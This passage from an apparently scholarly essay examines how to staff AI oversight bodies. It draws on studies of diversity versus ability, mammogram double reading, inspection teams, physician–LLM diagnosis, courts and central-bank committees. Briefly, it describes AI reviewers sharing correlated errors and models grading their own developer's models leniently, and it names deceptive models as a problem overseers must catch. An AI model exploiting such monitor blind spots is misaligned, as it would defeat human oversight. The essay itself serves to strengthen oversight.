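To show why the corrected theorem is trivial, Thompson describes a pool of six solvers, any of which can be drawn repeatedly. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six. The best fifty of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best solver, which couldn't happen in hiring because each applicant can be chosen only once. In the model, fifty copies do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares the entire pool with one of its members, and the pool does better because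 the assumptions guarantee that it always finds the best solution.

Hong and Page partly anticipated this objection. They wrote in their 2004 paper that the best solvers are identical only because the published version allows finitely many solutions, and that in a more general version they are similar but not identical. The point about copies still seems right as a criticism of the published theorem. Romaniega (2023) adds, in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, that once the random group is large enough for the theorem's purposes, it is certain to contain the best solver and to reach the best solution unanimously every time. Real committees are unlikely to work this way. Romaniega also changes the assumptions, partly by removing the copies, and derives a theorem in which ability beats diversity.

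Thompson also objected that the theorem can't explain the simulation's results, because the simulation doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. All the solvers are likely to get stuck at some of the same points. Thompson's other objection was that the random groups may have won because they were random rather than because they were diverse. When Thompson reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, those groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

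Several philosophers defended the original result. Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", but finds considerable value in the discussion of randomness. Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) argues that diversity did cause the result, and that the dispute shows the need for clearer measures of diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) points out that some kinds of diverse group regularly beat random ones, which undercuts Thompson's explanation. It also repeats the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes, with nine solvers per group, and reports that the random group won 97.6% of the time.

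These replies defend the simulation much better than they defend the theorem. But Grim and colleagues found a different weakness in the simulation, which matters more for choosing experts. Because the solutions have random values, a solver that does well on one landscape has no particular advantage on the next. All nine of the best solvers on one landscape used the step lengths 4 and 12, but none of the best nine on the next two landscapes used either. Grim and colleagues conclude that the "best" solvers were merely lucky.

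Real experts are supposed to do well on new problems of the same kind. Grim and colleagues therefore tried smoother landscapes, where nearby solutions have similar values and skill carries over from one landscape to another. On these landscapes, groups of the best solvers usually beat more diverse groups. The outcome also depended on how the group worked together and how many different search rules were available. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022) reports another replication and is more critical, concluding that Hong and Page's models can't provide reliable evidence about whether or when diversity beats ability.

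### What is left of the argument

Mayo-Wilson reads Hong and Page as showing that the rule of picking the best individuals isn't true by definition. That seems safe, as does Hong and Page's remark that a person's value depends on who else is working on the problem. The four-candidate example is enough to establish both. It also reproduces the surprising part of their result without any copies, since a pair drawn at random notices 71.0% of problems on average, compared with 67.3% for the top two scorers.

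Random or diverse groups don't do better as a general rule, and an appointer who knows enough to pick A and D has no reason to pick at random anyway. The introduction to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) notes that individual ability tends to matter more than diversity in difficult technical or mathematical problems, while diversity tends to matter more when people estimate a quantity. AI oversight involves both kinds of task, for example when a body has to check a safety argument and judge how likely an accident is.

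*Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, 2023) offers a simpler model that doesn't use copies. Each person has some probability of making progress with each of several skills, and a team fails only if every relevant skill fails for every member. The team does better if any member's ability rises, or if members overlap less while their abilities stay the same. In one comparison, ability mattered more than lack of overlap for easy problems and less for hard ones.

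The paper also adapts the model to security, where an attacker may try several lines of attack at once and the defenders have to stop them all. Suppose there are twenty possible lines of attack and two defenders, each with a 70% chance of stopping any of the ten they cover. If both cover the same ten, they have a 45.5% chance of stopping a single randomly chosen attack. If they cover different tens, the chance is 70%. With two simultaneous attacks, the chances of stopping both are 19.6% and 49%. An AI system with several serious flaws poses a similar problem, because catching one of them doesn't make the system safe. Catching most of the flaws still counts as failure in the model, so gaps in coverage greatly reduce the chance of success.

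### What an appointer would have to know

The case for choosing A and D depends on the mix of problems. If deceptive behaviour made up 80% of problems and the other two types 10% each, A and B would notice 87.4% of problems and A and D only 80.0%. A random pair would notice 74.5% on average, so it would also lose its advantage. If the other two types are equally common, A and B are the best pair when deception accounts for more than about 58% of problems.

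The calculation also requires each candidate's record by type of problem, which appointers rarely have. A CV may show that someone has worked on deceptive models, but not how many they missed. Nor could appointers tell from D's overall score of 36.7% that D notices 80% of skipped procedures.

Measuring those rates with planted flaws would take as much testing for people as for AI reviewers. If D noticed 16 of 20 planted examples of skipped procedure, the 80% estimate would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 60 examples.

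Rough knowledge may be enough for some choices. With everything else in the example unchanged, D is a better partner for A than B is as long as D notices more than half of skipped procedures. An appointer could reasonably believe that about a former safety inspector without running any tests. But if D's rate is below 70%, C becomes the best partner, and telling 70% from 80% takes much better data.

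The mix of problems the body will face is harder to estimate than the candidates' abilities, because AI systems change quickly and past incidents may be a poor guide. Choosing members individually has the same difficulty, because a candidate's average score depends on the mix of past cases. A candidate who looks strong overall may just be good at the problems that used to be common.

An appointer who doesn't trust any estimate of the mix could instead choose the group whose lowest detection rate for any type of problem is highest. A and B notice only 36% of skipped procedures, so their overall rate could fall that low if such problems became dominant. A and D notice at least 60% of every type, the highest minimum of any pair. But choosing A and D gives up 7.4 points if four-fifths of the problems turn out to be deceptive models.

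## Trials of complementary pairing in screening, inspection and diagnosis

Breast screening produces records of individual readers' judgments, and someone appointing AI overseers lacks such records for candidates. In most European programmes, two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). A reader may judge thousands a year, and follow-up reveals many of the cancers that readers miss. Researchers can use these records to work out how well different pairs do. They also have smaller records for software inspectors, who look for faults in documents and code, and for physicians who diagnose written cases. Most of these people worked separately, so the studies are about noticing problems and are little help in predicting whether members of an oversight body will speak up or whether anyone will listen.

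### Pairing strong readers with weak ones

Ayton, Gadala and colleagues (2013), in *Double Reading of Mammograms*, used data from a British trial in which 50 readers each read 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer. They simulated pairs of readers and counted a mammogram as flagged if either reader flagged it. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers flagged, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. Pairs with one high-sensitivity and one low-sensitivity reader had 3.5% higher sensitivity than pairs of readers with similar sensitivity, with no significant change in specificity.

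Some of this gain is arithmetic. Suppose strong readers miss a share a of cancers, weak readers miss a share b, and their misses are independent. Two strong readers both miss a², two weak readers both miss b², and a mixed pair misses ab. The average like-with-like pair therefore misses more than the mixed pair by

½(a² + b²) − ab = ½(a − b)²

which is never negative. If strong readers miss 10% and weak readers 40%, the two kinds of like-with-like pair miss 1% and 16%, or 8.5% on average, while mixed pairs miss 4%. The mixed pairs do better by 4.5 percentage points even though the weak readers aren't better at anything.

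If the 3.5% means percentage points, this arithmetic could explain all of it only if the two groups' miss rates differed by about 26 points. That is a wide gap. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, reports a test of twelve Dutch radiologists in which the best caught 91% of cancers and the worst 65%, and the averages of two groups would usually be closer together than that. So there is probably something left over for the arithmetic to miss. In terms of the difficulty functions, the full gain is

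½E[(θA − θB)²] = ½(a − b)² + ½Var(θA − θB)

The second term is positive if the gap between strong and weak readers varies from one cancer to another. It includes any benefit from complementary strengths, but it can also be positive when weak readers merely fall further behind on the hard cancers.

But when only one pair is needed, two strong readers are better than a mixed pair. In the example, two strong readers miss 1% of cancers and a mixed pair misses 4%. Mixing helps a screening programme because it has to pair its weak readers with somebody, but an oversight body can leave its weak candidates out.

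Ayton and colleagues also found that pairing high-sensitivity readers with low-specificity ones, who raise many false alarms, gave the highest sensitivity (91.8%) of the four groupings they tried. Pairing experienced readers with inexperienced ones, as Britain's National Health Service recommended, gave the lowest sensitivity (85.2%) but the highest specificity (72.2%). Which pairing is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

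### Three and a half million examinations

Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*, tested pairing on a far larger scale, using 3,592,414 examinations from screening programmes in Sweden, England and Norway. They classed each reader as high or low on cancers caught per 1,000 examinations and on examinations flagged per 1,000. They then compared random pairing with six strategies that paired readers who were similar or opposite on one or both measures.

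| Cancers caught per 1,000 examinations | Sweden | England | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pairing | 3.3 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| Opposite detection rates | 3.3 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| Similar detection rates | 3.3 | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| Opposite flagging rates | 3.1 | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| Similar flagging rates | 3.6 | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Opposite on both | 3.2 | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| Similar on both | 3.6 | 8.9 | 6.1 |

No strategy differed significantly from random pairing in cancers caught or examinations flagged in any country. The largest apparent gain in Norway was from 6.3 to 6.8 (confidence interval 5.3 to 8.3).

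A real effect could easily go undetected with intervals this wide. The Norwegian programme had about 7.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations, counting those that came to light before the next screening round. If, hypothetically, high-detection readers missed 25% of them, low-detection readers missed 40%, and their misses were independent, pairing opposites would catch about 0.04 more cancers per 1,000 examinations than random pairing would. A screening programme might well care about that difference, which is about 40 cancers per million examinations. But the study's confidence interval for this strategy in Norway, from 5.7 to 7.4 per 1,000, is about forty times as wide as the effect.

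The study also classed readers by their overall rates, regardless of which cancers they missed. Gommers and colleagues suggest that some readers may be better at spotting calcifications (small deposits of calcium) and others at spotting soft-tissue lesions, and that pairing them on this basis might work better. The study's method would have treated the two specialists and the generalist in the earlier example as interchangeable, because they had the same overall miss rate.

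Even the overall rates were noisy. The median reader in England had read about 4,500 examinations and, at the average rate, would have caught about 38 cancers. Chance alone would typically move that number by about six either way, so some readers were probably put in the wrong class. In most English centres, the second reader could also see the first reader's decision, which may have made the pairs more alike.

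The biggest limitation for an appointer is that the pairing strategies had to use every reader. The Dutch programme, for example, has about 4,000 new examinations a day and about 30 radiologists available to read them, so it can't give all the work to its best pair. Gommers and colleagues therefore tested ways to allocate a fixed set of readers, whereas an appointer selects a few members and turns the rest away. Their data suggest that selection could matter a great deal. In England, pairs of high-detection readers caught more than 10.5 cancers per 1,000 examinations and pairs of low-detection readers fewer than 7.6. Luck or differences between the women screened may explain part of that gap, but it is much larger than any difference between the pairing strategies.

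### Simulated pairs

Only one pair of readers assessed each examination in the 2023 study. To test more pairs, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, built a statistical model of each reader's decisions and simulated them. Pairing readers who had similar false-alarm rates reduced false alarms in all three countries. In Sweden, the share of healthy cases that a pair flagged fell from 4.74% to 4.50%, with no significant change in the share of cancers caught. No other strategy did better than random pairing, and some did worse. Pairing readers who had similar sensitivity lowered the number of cancers caught, and Gommers's dissertation advises against it.

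Both results follow from the arithmetic above. A pair misses a cancer only if both readers miss it, and clears a healthy case only if both readers clear it. Both happen more often, on average, when the readers are similar than when they are opposites. Pairs matched on sensitivity therefore miss more cancers, while pairs matched on false alarms have fewer needless discussions. A developer with several review panels might also reduce its false alarms by putting its most alarm-prone reviewers on one panel.

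However, the model was weakest at predicting disagreements about cancers, which matter most for pairing readers with complementary strengths. Its predictions of how often two readers disagreed had a correlation of at least 0.71 with the real figures for healthy cases, but as low as 0.53 for cancers, which are much rarer.

In *Benefits of independent double reading in digital mammography*, Brennan, Ganesan and colleagues compared all possible ways of pairing 16 radiologists who had read the same three sets of cases. Random pairing provided most of the benefit of a second reader, though some arrangements did better. Sixteen people can form eight pairs in 2,027,025 ways, so whichever arrangement does best on any one set of cases will do so partly by luck. Gommers and colleagues point out that the study wasn't designed to find a rule that a programme could use to pair readers in advance.

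Gommers's dissertation suggests looking at how readers search an image, because earlier research found that pairs with different search patterns made better diagnoses. For this reason, it proposes pairing experienced radiologists with inexperienced ones. That grouping had the lowest sensitivity in the study by Ayton and colleagues, so the idea needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### Teams of software inspectors

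Software researchers have tried giving inspectors different tasks as well as choosing different people. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, studied 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in an initial experiment and two repetitions. The developers inspected code in pairs. With the first method, both used the same checklist. With the second, one read the code as an analyst and the other as a tester, each with separate instructions and written work. The code modules contained between 8 and 16 known defects, most of them planted.

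Teams with divided roles found more of the defects, with less effort per defect. But the new roles also made each inspector work more actively with the code, for example by describing what a function does or writing test cases. Teams in which both members read as testers might have improved just as much, but the experiment had no such teams. Another study, *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams*, reports no significant difference between the two methods among 54 undergraduates who inspected software designs.

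Goswami, Walia and Singh (2015), in *Using Learning Styles of Software Professionals to Improve their Inspection Team Performance*, compared inspection teams by how much their members' learning styles differed. Nineteen professionals answered a questionnaire about how they prefer to take in information, such as through pictures or words. Each then spent an hour alone looking for 30 planted faults in a ten-page requirements document. The researchers combined the individual results to simulate every possible team of two to ten people, and sorted the teams by similarity of learning style. The most varied five-person teams found an average of 17.45 faults, compared with 13.42 for the most similar ones.

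This apparently large effect may have little to do with learning styles. To form the five-person teams, the researchers sorted the 19 people into five clusters by style. A "similar" team had to come from a single cluster of at least five people, so at most three clusters could have supplied one. If those clusters contained weak inspectors, their teams would have done badly regardless of style. Across all teams of a given size, differences in style accounted for at most 8.5% of the variation in faults found. The correlations were statistically significant for teams of three or more, but the analysis appears to treat every possible team as a separate observation. Nineteen people can form 11,628 teams of five, and these overlap far too much to count as independent results.

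In *Using Learning Styles to Staff and Improve Software Inspection Team Performance*, Goswami, Walia and Rathod (2016) again found an advantage for varied teams in two industrial studies. Miller and Yin (2004), in *A cognitive-based mechanism for constructing software inspection teams*, had already proposed choosing inspectors by cognitive type so that they would have less in common. But the railway-signalling experiment gave little support to that idea. An appointer would want to know how mixed teams compare with teams of the best individual inspectors, but none of these inspection studies reports this.

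### Physicians and language models

The Human Diagnosis Project is an online platform where physicians post medical cases and try to solve one another's. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 of its cases to compare individuals with groups. A scoring rule combined the ranked lists of diagnoses from each group's members, who never met, and gave more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list. A group counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top three.

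Specialists working alone on cases in their own field succeeded 66.3% of the time. On the same cases, pairs of people from other fields succeeded 77.7% of the time, and groups of nine succeeded 85.5% of the time. These results support adding people more than mixing them, because non-specialists working alone did almost as well as specialists (63.9%), and the study didn't compare the groups with equally large groups of specialists.

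Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested groups that combined physicians with language models. They took 2,133 cases from the same platform, with 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians, and gave the cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

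Individual merit could explain part of that, since four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. But it can't easily explain why adding one physician improved every model, including those that were better than the physician. Even the weakest model, which was worse than the average physician, generally made the groups it joined slightly better. These results come closest to supporting complementary selection, because they show a lower-scoring member contributing something a higher-scoring one lacked.

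The reason is that physicians and models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, individual physicians named it 30% to 38% of the time, and groups of five physicians named it 55% to 65% of the time.

Physicians and models still found many of the same cases hard. Individual physicians missed the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the best model missed it in 34%. If their misses were independent, both would miss it in about 17% of cases, but the published figures imply that both missed it in about 24%. Physicians may also have missed some diagnoses because they listed fewer, since the models had to give five and a physician could give just one.

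The method of combining answers also matters. Under the scoring rule, correct diagnoses accumulated points, while wrong ones were spread across many alternatives. A committee that reaches its answer through discussion may not get this benefit. The cases were also tidy summaries chosen by editors, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice. Language models have improved greatly since the ones tested, so physicians might now correct fewer of the models' errors.

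Still, the study gives an oversight body some reason to add an AI reviewer to a human panel, or a human to a panel of AI reviewers. It gives less reason to add a second AI reviewer, because when both diagnosticians in a pair were wrong, two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer than a model and a physician were.

### When AI reviewers make the same mistakes

The 2025 study *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this overlap on a large scale. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and people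 would presumably converge on them too. But one pair of models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no direct relationship between them.

Choosing AI reviewers from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. On the first set of questions, models from the same developer agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs did. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. On the second set, sharing a developer added about 7 points and higher accuracy added about 5.

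The study also simulated a job market in which twenty employers each chose a language model at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Part of the gap is no doubt because some applicants were unsuitable and some employers chose the same model. But if twenty AI reviewers could each raise only the quarter of concerns they ranked highest, many concerns might go unraised in the same way.

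In the same study, AI models that graded other models' answers also overrated the less accurate models, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company. If an oversight body used a developer's model to check that developer's next model, the reviewer would share some of the new model's weak spots.

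### AI as a second or third reader

Screening programmes have begun to try AI readers in real clinics, where false alarms affect patients. Gommers's dissertation describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists and an AI system separately read the same examinations. All three readers together found nearly 7% more cancers than the two radiologists alone, but they needed 46% more discussions to settle disagreements and called back 5% more women for tests. One radiologist paired with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did and called back 4% fewer women.

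The replacement result is encouraging for mixed panels, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing. AI systems now read mammograms about as well as individual radiologists or better, so the AI may simply have been a better reader than the radiologist it replaced. Some of the extra cancers detected might also never have caused harm. For an oversight body, the third-reader result suggests that adding a reviewer can catch more problems but also take up much of the time available for discussing them.

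Both arrangements depend on the human and the AI judging separately. In another experiment from the dissertation, nine radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without seeing the AI's results. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI had got wrong. They scored the radiologists on how often they would rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. Guessing would score 0.5. When the AI was right, seeing its results raised the radiologists' average score from 0.90 to 0.97. When the AI was wrong, the average fell from 0.38 to 0.21.

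Radiologists who see the AI's verdict first are thus more likely to repeat its mistakes, which removes part of the reason for using both a radiologist and an AI. Making them click a button to see the areas the AI had marked didn't help, but they could still see its overall rating as soon as they opened the case.

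## How the mix of expertise affects review boards

Members of a review board may well have a stake in what they review, unlike radiologists reading a mammogram. People who know a field well have often trained or worked with those they review, while outsiders without these ties tend to lack the knowledge too. Boards also seldom find out whether a decision was correct, so researchers have mostly studied how different kinds of members score and vote, and have had to infer who notices more.

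### Specialists reviewing work close to their own

The cleanest experiment comes from grant review. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues redesigned an American medical school's grant competition for research on endocrine (hormone) diseases. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers, only some of whom had published on these diseases, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact.

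Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by comparing each proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's publications. The most distant reviewer scored a proposal about 1.1 points higher than the closest one, or 0.9 points higher after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was overall. Proposals were assigned at random, so the difference can't be due to specialists receiving worse ones.

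Boudreau and colleagues think specialists mark down proposals close to their own work because they see more of the flaws, since everyone can see a proposal's promise but not its technical problems. If specialists were marking down rivals instead, they should have been especially harsh on the very closest proposals, or on close proposals that were also original, and they were not. The explanation that specialists see more flaws would be good news for an oversight body that wants them to notice problems. However, the study had no measure of which proposals were good, so some of the extra criticism may have been false alarms.

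The choice of reviewers also changed how the proposals ranked. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals using only the closest reviewers' scores, the average proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50 places on average, so this is a large change. Part of the change must be noise, though, because any two sets of reviewers would have disagreed a good deal. Differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores.

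Averaging members' scores can easily hide a flaw that a specialist has noticed. If one specialist on a panel of five scores a project one point lower than the others do, the average falls by only 0.2. Boudreau and colleagues doubt that adding non-specialists can make up for this, since they may all overlook the same flaw.

Specialists, like other reviewers, gave low scores to very unusual proposals. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel fifth of proposals did worst, and reviewers close to the subject were no more receptive to them than distant reviewers were. This result is less secure than the one about closeness, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal, and unusual ideas may be worse on average. Still, if experts undervalue ideas that don't fit what they know,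 they might also underrate an AI hazard unlike any earlier one.

### When reviewers know whose work it is

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examines reviewers at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area, but also more biased; an earlier draft (Li, 2013) specifies that the bias was in favour of those projects. The benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so replacing knowledgeable reviewers with impartial ones could make funding decisions worse.

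NIH reviewers, unlike those at the medical school, weren't randomly assigned to applicants, so Li needed to separate the effect of having a friendly reviewer from the possibility that well-known applicants are simply better. An online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* compares applicants whose work had been cited by the same number of reviewers. Those cited by more permanent committee members were of about the same quality as those cited by more temporary members. Comparing the two kinds of member is therefore closer to a fair test, though not as strong as real randomisation. The study also judged quality by citations, which may themselves favour well-connected researchers.

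The two studies seem to contradict each other, since specialists were harsher on work close to their own at the medical school and kinder to it at the NIH. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications in committee, whereas the medical school's reviewers worked alone and weren't told the applicants' names. Specialists may judge work more harshly when they understand it well, but be more lenient when they know the applicant. The studies differed in other ways too, so this is only a guess. If it is right, AI oversight bodies should expect results more like the NIH's, because their members always know whose system they are reviewing.

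Bias of this kind can also narrow the pool of future experts. Li told the American Economic Association that students may be put off by a field that looks like a club they don't belong to. A board that wanted specialists with no ties to the people under review would then have fewer to choose from.

A specialist's criticism can influence the other reviewers. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 reviewers from seven universities assessed 97 projects and could change their scores after seeing other reviewers' scores. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing critical ones than to raise it after seeing favourable ones. Whether the other reviewers came from a similar field made no measurable difference. A specialist's warning may therefore affect the result more than it would in a simple average of the original scores, but so may a non-specialist's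 false alarm.

### Judges from different parties

American federal appeals courts come close to a natural experiment in mixing members, because they assign three judges to most cases more or less at random. Researchers sort the judges by the party of the president who appointed them, which measures political outlook rather than expertise. The nearest equivalent on an AI oversight body would be a mix of people who think AI is very dangerous and people who don't.

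In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) found large differences between panels in cases on contested subjects such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation.

| Panel | Liberal rulings | Expected if judges voted independently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% | 52% |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 50% | 45% |
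| One Democratic, two Republican | 39% | 38% |
| Three Republican appointees | 34% | 32% |

The right-hand column is a rough calculation that assumes judges vote independently, at the sample's overall rates of liberal votes (51% for Democratic appointees and 38% for Republican ones). Under that assumption, counting votes would explain most of the difference between panels, even if no judge influenced another. But three judges who hear the same case don't vote independently. If they mostly agreed on which cases were strongest, a lone judge from the other party would rarely have the deciding vote, and adding one would change little.

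The individual votes are better evidence that judges influence one another. The party of the other two judges on a panel predicted a judge's vote at least as well as the judge's own party did. Sunstein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the other two had persuaded the judge or the judge had gone along with them to avoid dissenting alone. The difference matters to anyone who appoints a single sceptic to an oversight body, because if the sceptic merely goes along with the majority, the record won't show the disagreement.

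There were exceptions. In abortion and death-penalty cases, judges from the two parties voted differently, but their colleagues' party made no difference, apparently because the judges had firm convictions. In criminal appeals and a few other areas, neither the judges' own party nor their colleagues' party predicted their votes. Later work with far more data suggests that exceptions of this second kind are less common. Cohen (2025), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, used about 640,000 decisions and found that the political make-up of panels was associated with outcomes in types of case that account for about 90% of the total.

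### Whether one dissenter keeps a panel to the rules

Besides shifting a panel's politics, a lone member might stop the majority from ignoring established law. In 1998, Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller proposed that a judge from the minority party can act as this kind of "whistleblower". They tested the idea on the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. They used cases from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., between 1991 and 1995.

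In cases where the majority would probably have disliked the agency's position, panels with all three judges from one party accepted the agency's reading 7 times out of 21 (33%), while mixed panels accepted it 47 times out of 76 (62%). Because there were so few cases, the 29-point gap has a margin of error of about 23 points either way. The law also didn't always require courts to accept the agency's reading, since the doctrine let them reject one that was unreasonable or contradicted a clear law.

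A much larger study did not find this effect. Barnett, Boyd and Walker (2018), in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics*, analysed more than 1,600 decisions made by all thirteen federal appeals courts between 2003 and 2013. Mixed and single-party panels did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the doctrine. Among the most ideological panels, where a whistleblower should matter most, single-party panels were slightly more likely to accept readings they would be expected to dislike, the opposite of the predicted effect.

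Barnett and colleagues suggest that courts may have taken the doctrine more seriously by the 2000s, which would have left less for a whistleblower to do. Their wider range of courts could also explain the difference. In either case, the original result only weakly supports the idea that one dissenter makes a board follow its own rules. Legal scholars also disagree about the mechanism. Linkous and Tiller's *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine* defends the whistleblower theory against Kim's alternative, in which judges adjust their votes to the views of the wider court.

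Mixed panels still reach different results from uniform ones. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2024) covers more than 400,000 appeals from 1985 to 2020. It estimates that, in published decisions after 2000, panels of three Republican appointees reversed 39% of rulings by Republican-appointed trial judges. Compared with those panels, the reversal rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher with one Democratic appointee, 4.5 points higher with two, and 8.9 points higher with three. The majority alone does not explain this pattern, because the largest increase came when the last Republican appointee was replaced on a panel that already had a Democratic majority. The figures from Sunstein and colleagues show the same thing, with liberal rulings rising by 11 points at that step.

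Cohen and Dehejia also found that, after 2000, panels of three Democratic appointees reversed Republican-appointed trial judges about 1.6 percentage points more often than Democratic-appointed ones. Panels of three Republican appointees reversed Democratic-appointed trial judges about 1.3 points more often than Republican-appointed ones. The favouritism was strongest in politically charged cases, which suggests that it came more from a shared legal philosophy than from party loyalty. Reviewers who share a developer's general approach to safety might similarly find less fault with its decisions, even if they have never worked there or owned its shares.

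These comparisons all depend on judges being assigned almost at random. Levy's *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* challenges that assumption. Cohen and Dehejia found no sign of a problem in their own checks, and they cite research concluding that departures from randomness mostly have technical causes unrelated to politics. So the assignments are probably random enough for these comparisons, and they are certainly closer to random than appointments to an AI oversight body would be.

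Higher courts also pay attention to who is dissenting. According to LSE's *Judicial dissents from ideological allies in lower court cases are more likely* (2015), the full appeals court is more likely to rehear a case when the dissenting judge is an ideological ally of the majority. A dissent from an opponent is less informative, because the opponent might have dissented anyway. For the same reason, a warning about an AI system may get more attention if it comes from a member who usually sides with the developer. But such members may also be less likely to notice the problem or speak up about it, so an appointer can't choose members only for how persuasive their warnings would be.

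### Outsiders at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, has five senior Bank officials and four outsiders appointed by the government. All nine receive the same staff briefings and have one vote each, and the Bank publishes how they voted. At least one member dissented in 64% of the 142 meetings between June 1997 and March 2009. But the government and the Bank choose the members deliberately, so differences between insiders and outsiders may reflect who gets appointed rather than the effect of being an outsider.

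*Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policy-Making* (Besley, Meads and Surico, 2007) analysed 971 votes by 19 members. Besley was an outside member at the time. The paper estimated how strongly each member's preferred interest rate responded to the Bank's forecasts of inflation and economic output. Members differed in some respects, such as the general level of interest rates they favoured, but insiders and outsiders didn't differ significantly in their responses to the forecasts.

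*The Policy Choices and Reaction Functions of Bank of England MPC Members* reports, by contrast, that outsiders did respond to the forecasts differently from insiders. Insiders preferred higher rates, voted as a bloc more often and were more often on the winning side. Winning more votes is not evidence that the insiders were right, because five members who vote together always outvote the other four.

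These comparisons show whether members vote differently, but an appointer also wants to know whether outsiders have useful information that insiders lack. Hansen and McMahon (2010), in *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?*, looked for such information by checking who voted against the conventional wisdom, which they took from surveys of what financial firms expected to happen to interest rates. A member with no private information should vote as those firms would, apart from a constant leaning towards higher or lower rates, while a member with good private information should depart from the conventional wisdom more often, and in both directions.

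By this measure, outsiders had significantly better private information than insiders. Hansen and McMahon interpret this as different information rather than more, because participants in financial markets probably already know what the Bank's own officials think. A very well-informed insider could therefore appear to add nothing.

The measure also can't distinguish informed dissenters from members who merely like to look independent. Hansen and McMahon found signs that some outsiders were trying to look independent to improve their chances of reappointment. When reappointment became less likely for a time, for reasons unrelated to the members themselves, new outsiders departed from conventional wisdom much less than other new outsiders did, as if their private information were far less precise. Outsiders who weren't academics also appeared better informed at the beginning of their terms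 than at the end.

The effect of reappointment on members of an AI oversight body would depend on who reappoints them. Members hoping for another term from a developer might keep quiet about risks, while those hoping to impress a safety-minded ministry might exaggerate them. A single long term would weaken both incentives, though members could still be thinking about their next job.

Four years later, Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, analysed votes from the same period and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. This time they compared each member's vote with a belief shared by the whole committee, which could include staff forecasts and what colleagues had said. They found that insiders made more precise judgments, apparently because of earlier experience in central banking rather than because they held senior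 posts at the Bank.

The different measures may explain the contradiction. Outsiders may have more information that the financial markets lack, while insiders judge the economy better overall. An oversight body could face the same trade-off between former AI developers, who understand the systems, and people from other industries, who may recognise a kind of failure that the developers have never seen.

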